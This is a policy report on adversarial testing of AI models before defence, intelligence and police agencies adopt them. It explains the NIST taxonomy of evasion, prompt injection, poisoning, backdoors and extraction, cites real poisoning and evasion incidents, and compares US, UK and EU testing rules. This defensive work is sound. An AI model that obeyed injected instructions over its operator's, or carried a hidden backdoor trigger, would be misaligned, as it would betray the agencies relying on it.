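# Adversarial testing of AI models before security agencies adopt them

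## What adversarial testing examines

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI model, or a system that contains one, within agreed limits to find out how it fails against an intelligent opponent. The methods come from adversarial machine learning, a field that began with research on spam filters and worm detectors in the 2000s and now also covers image recognition, speech and the large language models behind chatbots. Such testing is more useful to defence, intelligence and policing bodies than to most organisations, because they can expect people to look for the failures.

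Suppose a supplier offers an intelligence agency a model that sorts incoming documents into urgent, routine and junk. The supplier tests it in the usual way, on 10,000 documents from the agency's archive, and it sorts 9,700 correctly. That tells the agency a good deal about how the model handles documents like those in the archive, but nobody wrote those documents with the model in mind. Some of next year's documents will come from people who want a particular message to be sorted as junk. They will rework the message until the model makes that mistake, rather than rely on chance errors like the 300 in the test. They need only one such error, so the model's average accuracy doesn't measure how well it resists them.

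Attackers like this have targeted real filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) that passed the images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector. The attackers had only cropped, masked and blurred the images, which takes no advanced mathematics. The count leaves out any page that fooled the detector outright, so it is a poor guide to how often such tricks work. Attackers have also tried to change a model itself. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to corrupt its spam filter, which kept learning from the mail it received, so that later malicious emails would get through.

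### The model and the system

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer starts with training data, here perhaps several years of old documents and the pile analysts chose for each, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the model makes only small errors on those examples. Running the finished model on a new document is called inference.

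Testers mostly attack a model and observe its outputs because its weights can't be read the way a program's source code can. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, calls weights "meaningless to scan" because on their own they reveal nothing about how a model will behave. That is slightly too strong, since researchers have proposed ways to search a network for planted behaviour.

The agency will use the sorting model as part of a larger system that includes a mail gateway, software that extracts text from PDFs, a queue, a log and analysts. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes a deployed AI system as a model plus an "infrastructure layer", which hosts the model and supplies computing power and security monitoring.

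A model's test result, good or bad, doesn't carry over to the system that uses it. A document the model misfiles as junk may do no harm if analysts check a sample of the junk pile every evening. But a language model that can search the agency's files may leak one that was never in its training data, and a test of the model without those files wouldn't reveal this. A test report is therefore hard to interpret unless it states whether the testers attacked the model or the system.

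### The NIST classification

The most widely usable taxonomy of attacks is by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

Three attack goals apply to every system. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use of the model. An attack on integrity makes the model perform against its intended purpose and produce the output the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, which can be the training data or the model's weights or design.

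Attacks can occur during training or deployment, and an attacker's access depends on who they are. Anyone with an email address can control some of the sorter's inputs. If the agency retrains the sorter on its incoming mail, the same stranger also controls a small part of the training data, which is the kind of access the Gmail attackers used. A stranger probably lacks query access, the ability to submit inputs and see what the model returns, but a contractor or a dishonest employee would have it. Suppliers can have more access than any of these people, since they may control the weights or the source code of the training algorithm.

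A tester with white-box access knows the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks more strictly, as those in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. They call an attack "gray-box" if the attacker has the weights but not the data. By that standard, an agency that downloads a model with published weights can usually run only a gray-box test, because few developers of large models publish key details of their training data.

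White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal about the model, and testers run them mainly to see how a system holds up against a worst-case opponent. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do. However, an outsider can narrow the gap by building a substitute model, using full knowledge of it to work out an attack, and then trying that attack on the target. An agency that has the model's weights but runs only black-box tests will probably overestimate the system's robustness.

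With those terms in place, the main attacks look like this.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Goal in the NIST taxonomy | Stage | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output | Integrity | Deployment | Control of an input; query access for the black-box form |
| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Deployment | Query access, or control of a document or web page that the model will take in |
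| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or model weights so that the trained model misbehaves | Availability or integrity | Training | Control of some training data, the weights or the training code |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour, by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input | Integrity; also privacy for generative models | Training, then deployment | As for poisoning, plus a way to put the trigger in an input |
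| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model use far more time and energy than normal | Availability | Deployment | Query access |
| Model extraction | Rebuilds a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries | Privacy | Deployment | Query access |
| Membership inference | Works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | Privacy | Deployment | Query access |

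Poisoning does not fit neatly under one goal, and this matters for testing. If an opponent slips documents into the training data that make the sorter bad at everything, analysts will stop using it, and the attack has compromised availability. Researchers did this to a spam filter in 2008 by training it on spam stuffed with ordinary words, after which it rejected more legitimate mail. If the poisoned sorter instead works well except on one group's documents, the attack has compromised integrity. Vassilev and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy checks usually catch poisoning that ruins the whole model. Those checks can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. A statement that a model was tested for poisoning therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of poisoning.

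One attack can also make another easier. An attacker who has extracted a model can study the copy to design white-box attacks against the original, and membership inference can be a step towards recovering whole records from the training data. Even an agency that doesn't much care whether anyone copies its document sorter has reason to test for extraction, because an opponent could practise attacks on the copy.

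Everything so far applies to predictive models, which assign labels or numbers to inputs. Generative models produce text, images or other content. NIST gives them a separate taxonomy, mainly because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in an incoming document can therefore act as a command. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text where the model will take it in, and the user is often the victim. Prompt injection can serve any of the three goals, as well as a fourth that NIST adds for generative models, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

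Generative models can do predictive jobs, so NIST's two categories can overlap in procurement. A supplier may well have built the document sorter on a language model. Someone who wants a message filed as junk could then either make it look like junk or include a line telling the model to file it there, so the agency would need to test against the attacks on both of NIST's lists. The index at the front of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is incomplete as a checklist for this, because its generative list omits model extraction, which the body discusses for language models. NIST's web page for the taxonomy also carries a notice, dated June 2025, of an error on the first page of the index.

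### The older triad

Security staff in defence already work with a slightly different list of three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Agencies rate each system low, moderate or high for each property under CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems. The instruction still appeared in November 2025 on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), which lists the US defence department's cybersecurity policies. The department applies the same three ratings to AI systems.

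The three ratings stay separate instead of being reduced to the highest one, which helps testers plan. The document sorter might rate high for integrity but low for availability if analysts could go back to sorting by hand for a week. Evasion and backdoors would then deserve more of the testers' time than attacks that slow the model down.

Availability means nearly the same thing in both lists, but integrity differs. In the older triad, integrity mostly concerns whether someone has improperly altered or destroyed information. NIST also counts evasion attacks as integrity violations, though they make a model misclassify a document without altering anything the agency holds, including the model's weights and the database. A security team that checks integrity by comparing digital fingerprints of files will not detect such an attack.

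The worst mismatch is between "confidentiality" and "privacy". Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common word in cybersecurity, but explain that their field has tended to use "privacy" for both the theft of a model and the exposure of its training data. CNSS treats privacy as a separate discipline concerned with personally identifiable information. Under that definition, extracting a model that recognises tanks is a breach of confidentiality but not of privacy, while membership inference against a model that a police force has trained on its case files is a breach of both. A finding about model extraction labelled "privacy" could therefore easily be sent to the official responsible for personal data, who may have little to do with model extraction.

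### Tests that answer other questions

Accuracy testing looks for errors, hallucinations and flaws in implementation, which Vassilev calls inherent risk. Adversarial risk requires a motivated attacker. NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover plain inaccuracy, so an agency still has to test for it separately. It should look at the two sets of results together, because training a model to resist evasion usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. A supplier who fixes a problem found in the adversarial test may therefore have made the accuracy figures out of date.

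Penetration testing is the established practice of hiring people to break into networks and software. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness* (2021) traces conventional attacks to human errors or omissions in code, and attacks on AI to limits inherent in the algorithms and to their reliance on data. A programmer can patch a coding error that a penetration tester finds, but there is often no equivalent patch for a model that misfiles a reworded document. Most of the available defences seem to work in practice but have no proof behind them.

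An agency needs both conventional security testing and testing specific to AI, and the two overlap. Several common file formats for storing models can run hidden code when someone loads the file, and a conventional scan may catch that code even though it can't interpret the weights. The Department of Defense lists 23 threats to deployed AI systems, including evasion, extraction and membership inference as well as misconfiguration and broken access control. It also warns that scanning tools made for AI do not yet replace conventional ones. This seems right, if only because an opponent who can copy the weights from a badly protected server has no reason to rebuild the model query by query.

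Confusing adversarial tests with evaluations of dangerous capabilities is the mistake most likely to mislead a buyer. Capability evaluations examine what a model could help a criminal or a hostile state to do, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network. Adversarial tests examine how the model itself can be attacked, which would harm the agency that relies on it. Slides from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, put the cybersecurity of AI-enabled systems and the threats from malicious use of AI in separate categories. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. For example, a sorter that can output only "urgent", "routine" or "junk" can't help anyone make a bomb, but it may still be trivial to evade.

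Developers and security agencies both have reason to test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model around the restrictions on its output. Developers worry mainly about what the public might do with the answers. Jailbreaks matter to an agency when they bypass a restriction that protects it, such as a rule that stops an assistant from quoting files the user isn't cleared to see.

The term "red teaming" can refer to different kinds of testing. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including risks from misuse of the system. A supplier can therefore provide a long and honest red-team report on whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent, but not cover whether a stranger's document can make the message sorter lose a message.

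## What current rules require before adoption

US defence and intelligence agencies must test the AI they adopt, but the public rules rarely require testers to attack it and hardly ever specify which attacks to try. An agency could arguably meet its general duty with an ordinary accuracy test. Congress listed several attacks in a law of December 2025, but only as topics for a policy that the Pentagon had to write by June 2026, and that policy doesn't seem to be public. The British and European rules that name attacks are either voluntary or exempt national security work.

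### The June 2026 memorandum

The main American rule is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It binds the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. National security systems are, roughly, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and cryptography. The memorandum does not cover city and state police forces.

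The policy has four parts, and testing falls under "assurance". Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also take "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, to protect properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. This duty applies to every AI system an agency adopts, from document sorters to missile guidance software.

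It's much less clear what would count as enough testing. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That covers both fog and an enemy who has painted a tank to fool an image classifier, so a contractor who tested only in fog could plausibly claim to have met the definition.

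The only specific attack in the memorandum is "malicious distillation", a form of model extraction in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. It appears in an order to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI. This help may include joint red-team exercises, but the order does not require an agency to test whether a model is vulnerable to extraction before buying it.

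The assurance part also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers can check some of this, for instance by cutting the system off from the supplier's servers to see whether it keeps working. But testing can't prevent a supplier from sending out a changed model later, which is presumably why the memorandum mentions contract clauses.

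Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including test and evaluation arrangements.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to staff "without delay", and it gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly. Its instruction about testing is vague by comparison, so an official who has to choose between a fast rollout and another month of adversarial testing has clear guidance only about speed.

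### The documents that were due in the autumn

Most of the detail was supposed to come in further documents, with deadlines of 90 and 120 days:

- By 3 September, the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out how the committee works.
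- By the same date, the White House had to issue a classified annex, and the Secretary of War had to update the directive on autonomous weapons.
- By 3 October, intelligence and defence leaders had to develop a joint strategy on AI risk, with guidance that sets baseline security practices.
- Also by 3 October, they had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, including methods for high-security systems.

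None of the unclassified documents seems to be public as of early December 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a part in both of the October documents, describes its AI security work on the page of NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and neither document appears there. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.)

This isn't strong evidence that the October documents don't exist. White House officials had to review both before publication, so 3 October was not a publication deadline. The testing methods can also be classified, so a cleared official may already have a copy that the public will never see. The governance policy is harder to explain, because the memorandum ordered the two bodies to issue it by September, not just submit a draft.

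The testing methods could be much more specific than the memorandum. The NSA defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which roughly corresponds to poisoning, evasion and data leaks. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, notes that the memorandum brings testing in-house, whereas earlier policy relied on a voluntary route through NIST. If so, the people who write the methods will know more about real opponents than a standards body does, but outside researchers will probably find it harder to spot what the methods miss.

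The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is more specific than the other rules, which are generally vague. The White House wants this directive updated, but no newer version seems to have appeared. It requires realistic testing to show that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon works against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It doesn't list attacks on machine learning, but a test without an opponent would be hard to reconcile with that wording. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a model that sorts documents.

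The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The range might eventually matter as much as the written methods, since a small agency has nowhere of its own to stage a serious test attack.

### The 2024 rules it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), issued by President Biden in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The most important guidance for testing was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies built procedures around this framework, and some of those procedures may remain in place until each agency rewrites its policies.

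The framework tied the duty to test to how an agency used a system. A use was "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety, privacy, civil liberties and the like. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or strongly influenced any of these activities:

- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action;
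- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job or immigration status;
- deciding a person's immigration classification;
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons;
- running malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended operation, uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure;
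- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI as the sole means.

It also covered activities on OMB's then-current civilian list if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate directive.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks and likely benefits, including the ways it might fail. It also had to test the system in a realistic setting, and was not supposed to use it unless the test confirmed that it would work and that its risks would be under control. Where practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it. Other practices covered discrimination between groups, operator training, human oversight and regular monitoring after deployment.

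These minimum practices didn't name any attack. The list of uses mostly reflects how badly a mistake could hurt people, rather than how much an opponent would gain by causing one. The document sorter wasn't on the list, so the agency would have had to decide for itself whether the sorter's output was a principal basis for decisions that put national security at risk. It could easily have decided that it wasn't, since analysts still read the documents. But an opponent would still have gained from getting its message sorted into the junk pile.

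An agency's chief AI officer could also waive an individual practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers each year.

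*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, criticises the new memorandum, NSPM-11, for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The earlier framework was more detailed on civil liberties, but the comparison is less one-sided for adversarial testing. The framework had firmer testing procedures, including a clear instruction not to use a system that failed, though they applied only to high-impact uses. NSPM-11 extends a general duty to test to every AI system these agencies adopt, but so far has no public procedure for doing so.

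### The defence act for 2026

Congress set its own requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Three sections matter most to the Pentagon, and each requires something different.

The longest list of attacks is in the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Secretary of Defense had 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of AI. It has to address protection against these threats:

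- model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model;
- model tampering;
- data leakage;
- adversarial prompt injection;
- model extraction;
- jailbreaks;
- supply chain attacks.

The list omits evasion, which is odd for a military law because evasion has obvious military uses, such as camouflage patterns that fool an image classifier. It also omits membership inference, though that would probably count as data leakage. Congress introduced the list with the word "including", so the Secretary can add to it. The Pentagon's 2025 tailoring guide already covers evasion.

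The larger weakness is that the section does not require testing against the threats it lists. Standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring" are a separate item in the policy, meant to keep systems resilient against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. A policy could therefore require input filters against prompt injection, leave prompt injection out of its testing standards, and still address every item Congress asked for. A better policy would require testers to try to get prompt injections past the filters.

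The same section ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI and assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies based in or operating from foreign countries of concern. Neither the policy nor the report seems to be public. The report could have gone to the committees without public notice, but a policy meant to govern the whole department would be harder to keep secret.

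The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to amend the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department. It must cover supply chain risks, including data poisoning, as well as adversarial tampering and the theft or exposure of systems and data.

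This section protects the weights, the source code, the training data and the software that evaluates whether a system is trustworthy. Protecting the evaluation software makes sense because an opponent who stole it could practice against it or change it so that a bad model passed.

Congress wanted the requirements to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. It also told the Secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development, which gives suppliers an argument against expensive tests. The section doesn't expressly require anyone to attack a model. It requires a progress update to the congressional defence committees by mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. Contractors have no duties under the section until the procurement rules change.

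The third section, the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), has the firmest timetable. It required the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026, led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. By 1 June 2027, the team must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use the framework to assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

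A system is major only if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would have serious effects or which the department already rates as high-impact. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's ordinary functions, such as personnel and administration. This last condition excludes very little. The user threshold excludes many systems, so a targeting aid that 40 specialists use would escape the compulsory assessment, while a scheduling assistant with 5,000 users might not. The number of users is a reasonable guide to how much disruption a failure would cause in an office, but a poor guide to how much an enemy would want to cause that failure.

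Many of these assessments will also come years after the decision to rely on the systems, because the framework covers models the department already uses and the work is due by 2028. The team must write guidelines for evaluating future models too, and those could influence adoption more. Congress didn't name any attack in this section of the law.

The framework must also let the Pentagon use assessments by other federal agencies. That would avoid much duplicated work on the model itself, but the Pentagon would still have to run adversarial tests on the system it builds around the model.

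### Public models inside classified networks

In the same act, the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* applies to the intelligence agencies. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available AI models that an agency runs in a classified environment. Without this provision, an agency might have treated a downloaded model as ordinary office software.

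Running a model on an isolated network prevents outsiders from querying it, so extraction and membership inference become mainly insider threats. Isolation doesn't remove a backdoor that someone planted before the agency downloaded the model. It also doesn't stop evasion or prompt injection if the model reads documents that opponents wrote, and reading such documents is central to intelligence work.

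The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director chooses, must set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. Congress listed what the standards should cover: performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The list doesn't mention security, robustness or adversarial testing, though an official could include adversarial testing under safety or trustworthiness. The standards must address common uses, including machine translation and object detection and recognition, all of which an opponent can try to evade.

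The section also requires the chief AI officer to set standards for a secure computing environment, at suitable levels of classification, where agencies can test models before acquiring them. This is one of the few provisions in American law that clearly put testing before purchase. However, it doesn't require agencies to test models, and there is no deadline for either set of standards.

### Civilian agencies and federal police

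OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs AI in the rest of the federal government. It doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system, so one organisation can work under two sets of rules. The FBI, for example, would follow NSPM-11 for a tool in a classified counter-intelligence system and M-25-21 for one that helps with ordinary criminal cases.

M-25-21 kept the idea of high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Several police uses, such as identifying criminal suspects, are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment in a way that reflects what they expect in the real world. An agency without access to the underlying model or source code must use another method, such as querying the system,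 which amounts to black-box testing. As in the 2024 framework, the minimum practices don't name any attack, and a chief AI officer can waive them.

NSPM-11 calls for the missing governance policy to be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. If the policy's writers take that literally, national security agencies may again have something close to the 2024 high-impact test, including its failure to cover systems that harm nobody directly but that an opponent would want to fool.

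### The voluntary programme for new models

A separate federal programme also tests AI models, and a buyer could easily mistake it for the kind of testing described here. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* describes the June 2026 executive order behind it, which directs the government to develop a benchmark of models' cyber capabilities (roughly, how good they are at hacking). If a model scores high enough to be "covered", the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the public release, but the developer can refuse.

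The government finalised the programme in August but had not released its text by September. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that NSA was taking a key role and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith" when they could ask for verifiable evidence. Without the programme's text or the participants' names, the public has to take a fair amount about it on faith.

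Even full publication wouldn't help much with an adoption decision, because the benchmark is a capability evaluation, not an adversarial test. A supplier that says the government has tested its model should have to specify which test.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It is voluntary, though much of it uses the word "shall". Under the code, developers should test models and systems before release, and the organisations that run them should test again before deployment, preferably with independent security testers. The code lists data poisoning, model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference as attacks to consider when assessing threats to a system. Developers should also check that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer its hidden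 parts or its training data, which comes close to requiring an extraction test.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard isn't binding by itself, but a buyer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. The machine learning security principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre are also guidance. Under these principles, developers should model the threats to a system and look for weaknesses inherent in machine learning.

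The Ministry of Defence's own binding rule, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across British defence. It requires teams to verify and validate AI systems throughout their life cycle, including in the military projects for which the code is only advice.

The EU's AI Act has the clearest list of attacks in any binding law discussed here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protections must address poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err (evasion), and attacks on confidentiality. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service. As in the American defence act, the attacks and the testing are in separate provisions, although a provider would struggle to show that a system resists evasion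 without testing for it.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. Many police uses count as high-risk, so suppliers to police forces have duties that suppliers to intelligence services don't. If an intelligence service later lends its system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the system comes into scope. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those the police use.

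The phrase "adversarial testing" appears in the Act's duties for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Those tests are meant to find large-scale risks to society, so they resemble capability evaluations more than an attack on one agency's system.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What sets off a duty to test | Attacks it names | Position in December 2026 |
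|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | US defence, intelligence and other national security agencies | Adopting any AI | Distillation, only in helping companies | In force; detailed documents apparently not public |
| 2024 framework | US agencies using AI in national security systems | A high-impact use | None in its minimum practices | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Weapons directive | US Department of Defense | Autonomous functions in a weapon | None specific to AI; adversaries' countermeasures in general | 2023 version; update was due in September |
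| Section 1512 | US Department of Defense | None directly; orders testing standards | Serialization, tampering, leakage, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks, supply chain | Law in force; policy was due in June |
| Section 1513 | Pentagon contractors, once procurement rules change | None directly | Data poisoning, tampering, theft | Law in force; framework has no deadline |
| Section 1533 | US Department of Defense | Being a major AI system | None | Framework due June 2027 |
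| Section 6603 | US intelligence agencies | None directly; orders testing standards | None | Law in force; standards have no deadline |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, outside national security systems | A high-impact use | None in its minimum practices | In force |
| Voluntary US programme | Nobody | A developer's agreement | None; it measures hacking ability | Finalised in August |
| British code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Release or deployment | Data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference | Published |
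| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, except purely national security ones | Putting a high-risk system on the market or into service | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | Law since 2024; high-risk duties set for August 2026, with a delay proposed |

The American rules that require an agency to test a model don't name the attacks to try. Those that do name attacks leave the testing to policies and frameworks that aren't public or don't exist yet. Only the EU's law names evasion, probably the most studied attack, and that law doesn't apply to armies or intelligence services. An agency that adopts a model this winter can therefore comply with every public rule that binds it without testing the model against any attack. If it wants its supplier to run adversarial tests, the contract will have to require them and name each attack.

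## Which conditions should lead to a test

The public rules leave most of the decision to the agency, so it needs a way to decide when to attack a model that doesn't depend on who is deciding. A list of testing conditions can provide one. A testing condition is a fact about a system, its use or a change to it that requires the agency to run an adversarial test. One plausible condition is that strangers write the documents the model reads. A high price isn't a plausible condition, because it has no bearing on how an opponent could attack the model.

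### What existing guidance offers

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, Alan Turing Institute, January 2024) examines how British security bodies could vet AI that outside companies helped to build. It draws on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. It proposes a "system card", a structured record in which the supplier and the agency collect evidence about the whole system. The security evidence "may include" reports from red teaming and adversarial tests, alongside compliance with standards and plans for hosting data, so a supplier could fill in the security part of the card without anyone having attacked the model.

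Powell and Oswald think adversarial testing may offer useful evidence when an agency oversees only the deployment of a system. An agency that also controls the design can build security in, perhaps by adopting a security standard. This is sensible advice about where to put effort, but an agency that designed its own system still needs a test, because it can't know whether the design resists attack until someone tries. Their study is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of which tests work. One official hoped most companies were good at other kinds of testing but suspected they were missing security, and several people wanted more research before anyone settled on a method.

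The Department of Defense's tailoring guide of July 2025 starts from a system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which staff set according to its mission, the impact of a failure and the information it handles. The guide then lists threats and security controls for each phase of the system's life, and the people responsible choose the ones they consider appropriate and feasible. For the development phase, it lists penetration testing of both models and the infrastructure that hosts them. It also recommends testing in a realistic, contested environment to check that protections against supply chain threats work. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so two commands could buy the same model for the same job and only one might run adversarial tests on it.

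The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation. Organisations should use it when they update such a system, "where feasible", and in their annual review of security controls. In principle, an older system should therefore come under the guide within about a year.

A useful set of conditions has to cover both how bad a failure would be and whether an opponent could cause it. The three ratings are a good start, but they measure only the first. A model that predicts engine faults from sealed sensors on the agency's own aircraft might rate high for integrity even though an opponent has no practical way to feed it data.

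### Conditions to check before adoption

The decision to test can start with the consequences of a wrong output. If an error could get someone killed, arrested or wrongly cleared to see secrets, the agency should test every attack on integrity that an opponent has some way to attempt, which may include evasion, prompt injection and poisoning. Powell and Oswald's card includes a question about whether anyone will use the output in legal proceedings, which is a practical check for a police force. The severity of the consequences mainly determines how much effort the testers should put in, because it doesn't make any particular attack easier.

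If an opponent can influence a model's inputs, the model should be tested for evasion and, if it is a language model, for prompt injection. Agencies could easily overlook inputs that nobody types in. For example, an opponent can influence a drone image by parking a truck under a net, or a web search by publishing a page. The Department of Defense also describes a cruder method, spamming a system with "chaff data" to sway its outputs. If the model keeps learning from its inputs, an opponent who can influence them can also poison the model.

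Extraction and membership inference become practical when outsiders can query the model, as they can with a police force's public chatbot or a tool that allied services can log into. An attacker with query access can also try altered inputs until one works, or run up the agency's computing bill, which the tailoring guide calls "cost harvesting". An agency should count some of its own staff as outsiders, because an officer with a clearance may still have no right to know who another unit's informants are.

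An attacker's queries are more dangerous when the model was trained on classified or personal data. Membership inference against a model trained on informants' reports, for example, might reveal who had talked to the police. But if everyone who can query the model is already allowed to read all of its training records, an attacker among them would learn little about those records, and the testers can test for other attacks instead.

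An agency should test for poisoning and backdoors when it doesn't know where a model's weights or data came from. One official told Powell and Oswald that the provenance of data was the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, and they ask whether a supplier's failure to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag in defence. Applied strictly, this condition would cover nearly every large language model. An agency could make it workable by asking who could have tampered with the model and how far it trusts them. It has more reason to trust a model from a company that signs a contract and accepts audits than a file that an anonymous user put on a public website, even if neither comes with its training data.

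Prompt injection is much more serious when a model is allowed to act through tools. An assistant that only writes text can mislead its reader, but one that can send email or change a database can do harm before anyone reads its output. Powell and Oswald held their interviews in 2023, and their card covers how far a system is integrated with other technology but has no separate question about what it may do on its own. Agencies now need to ask that question too. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered work on agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Testers should attack such a system with its tools connected, or with harmless copies of them.

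The main reason to test a model against attacks on availability is that the agency relies on it and has no fallback. Powell and Oswald's card includes a question about how "load bearing" a system is across the organisation. Officials should be sceptical of the answer that staff could always go back to doing the work by hand. If a model sorts 50,000 documents a day, and the agency has 20 analysts who could each read 200, the analysts could cover 8% of the work.

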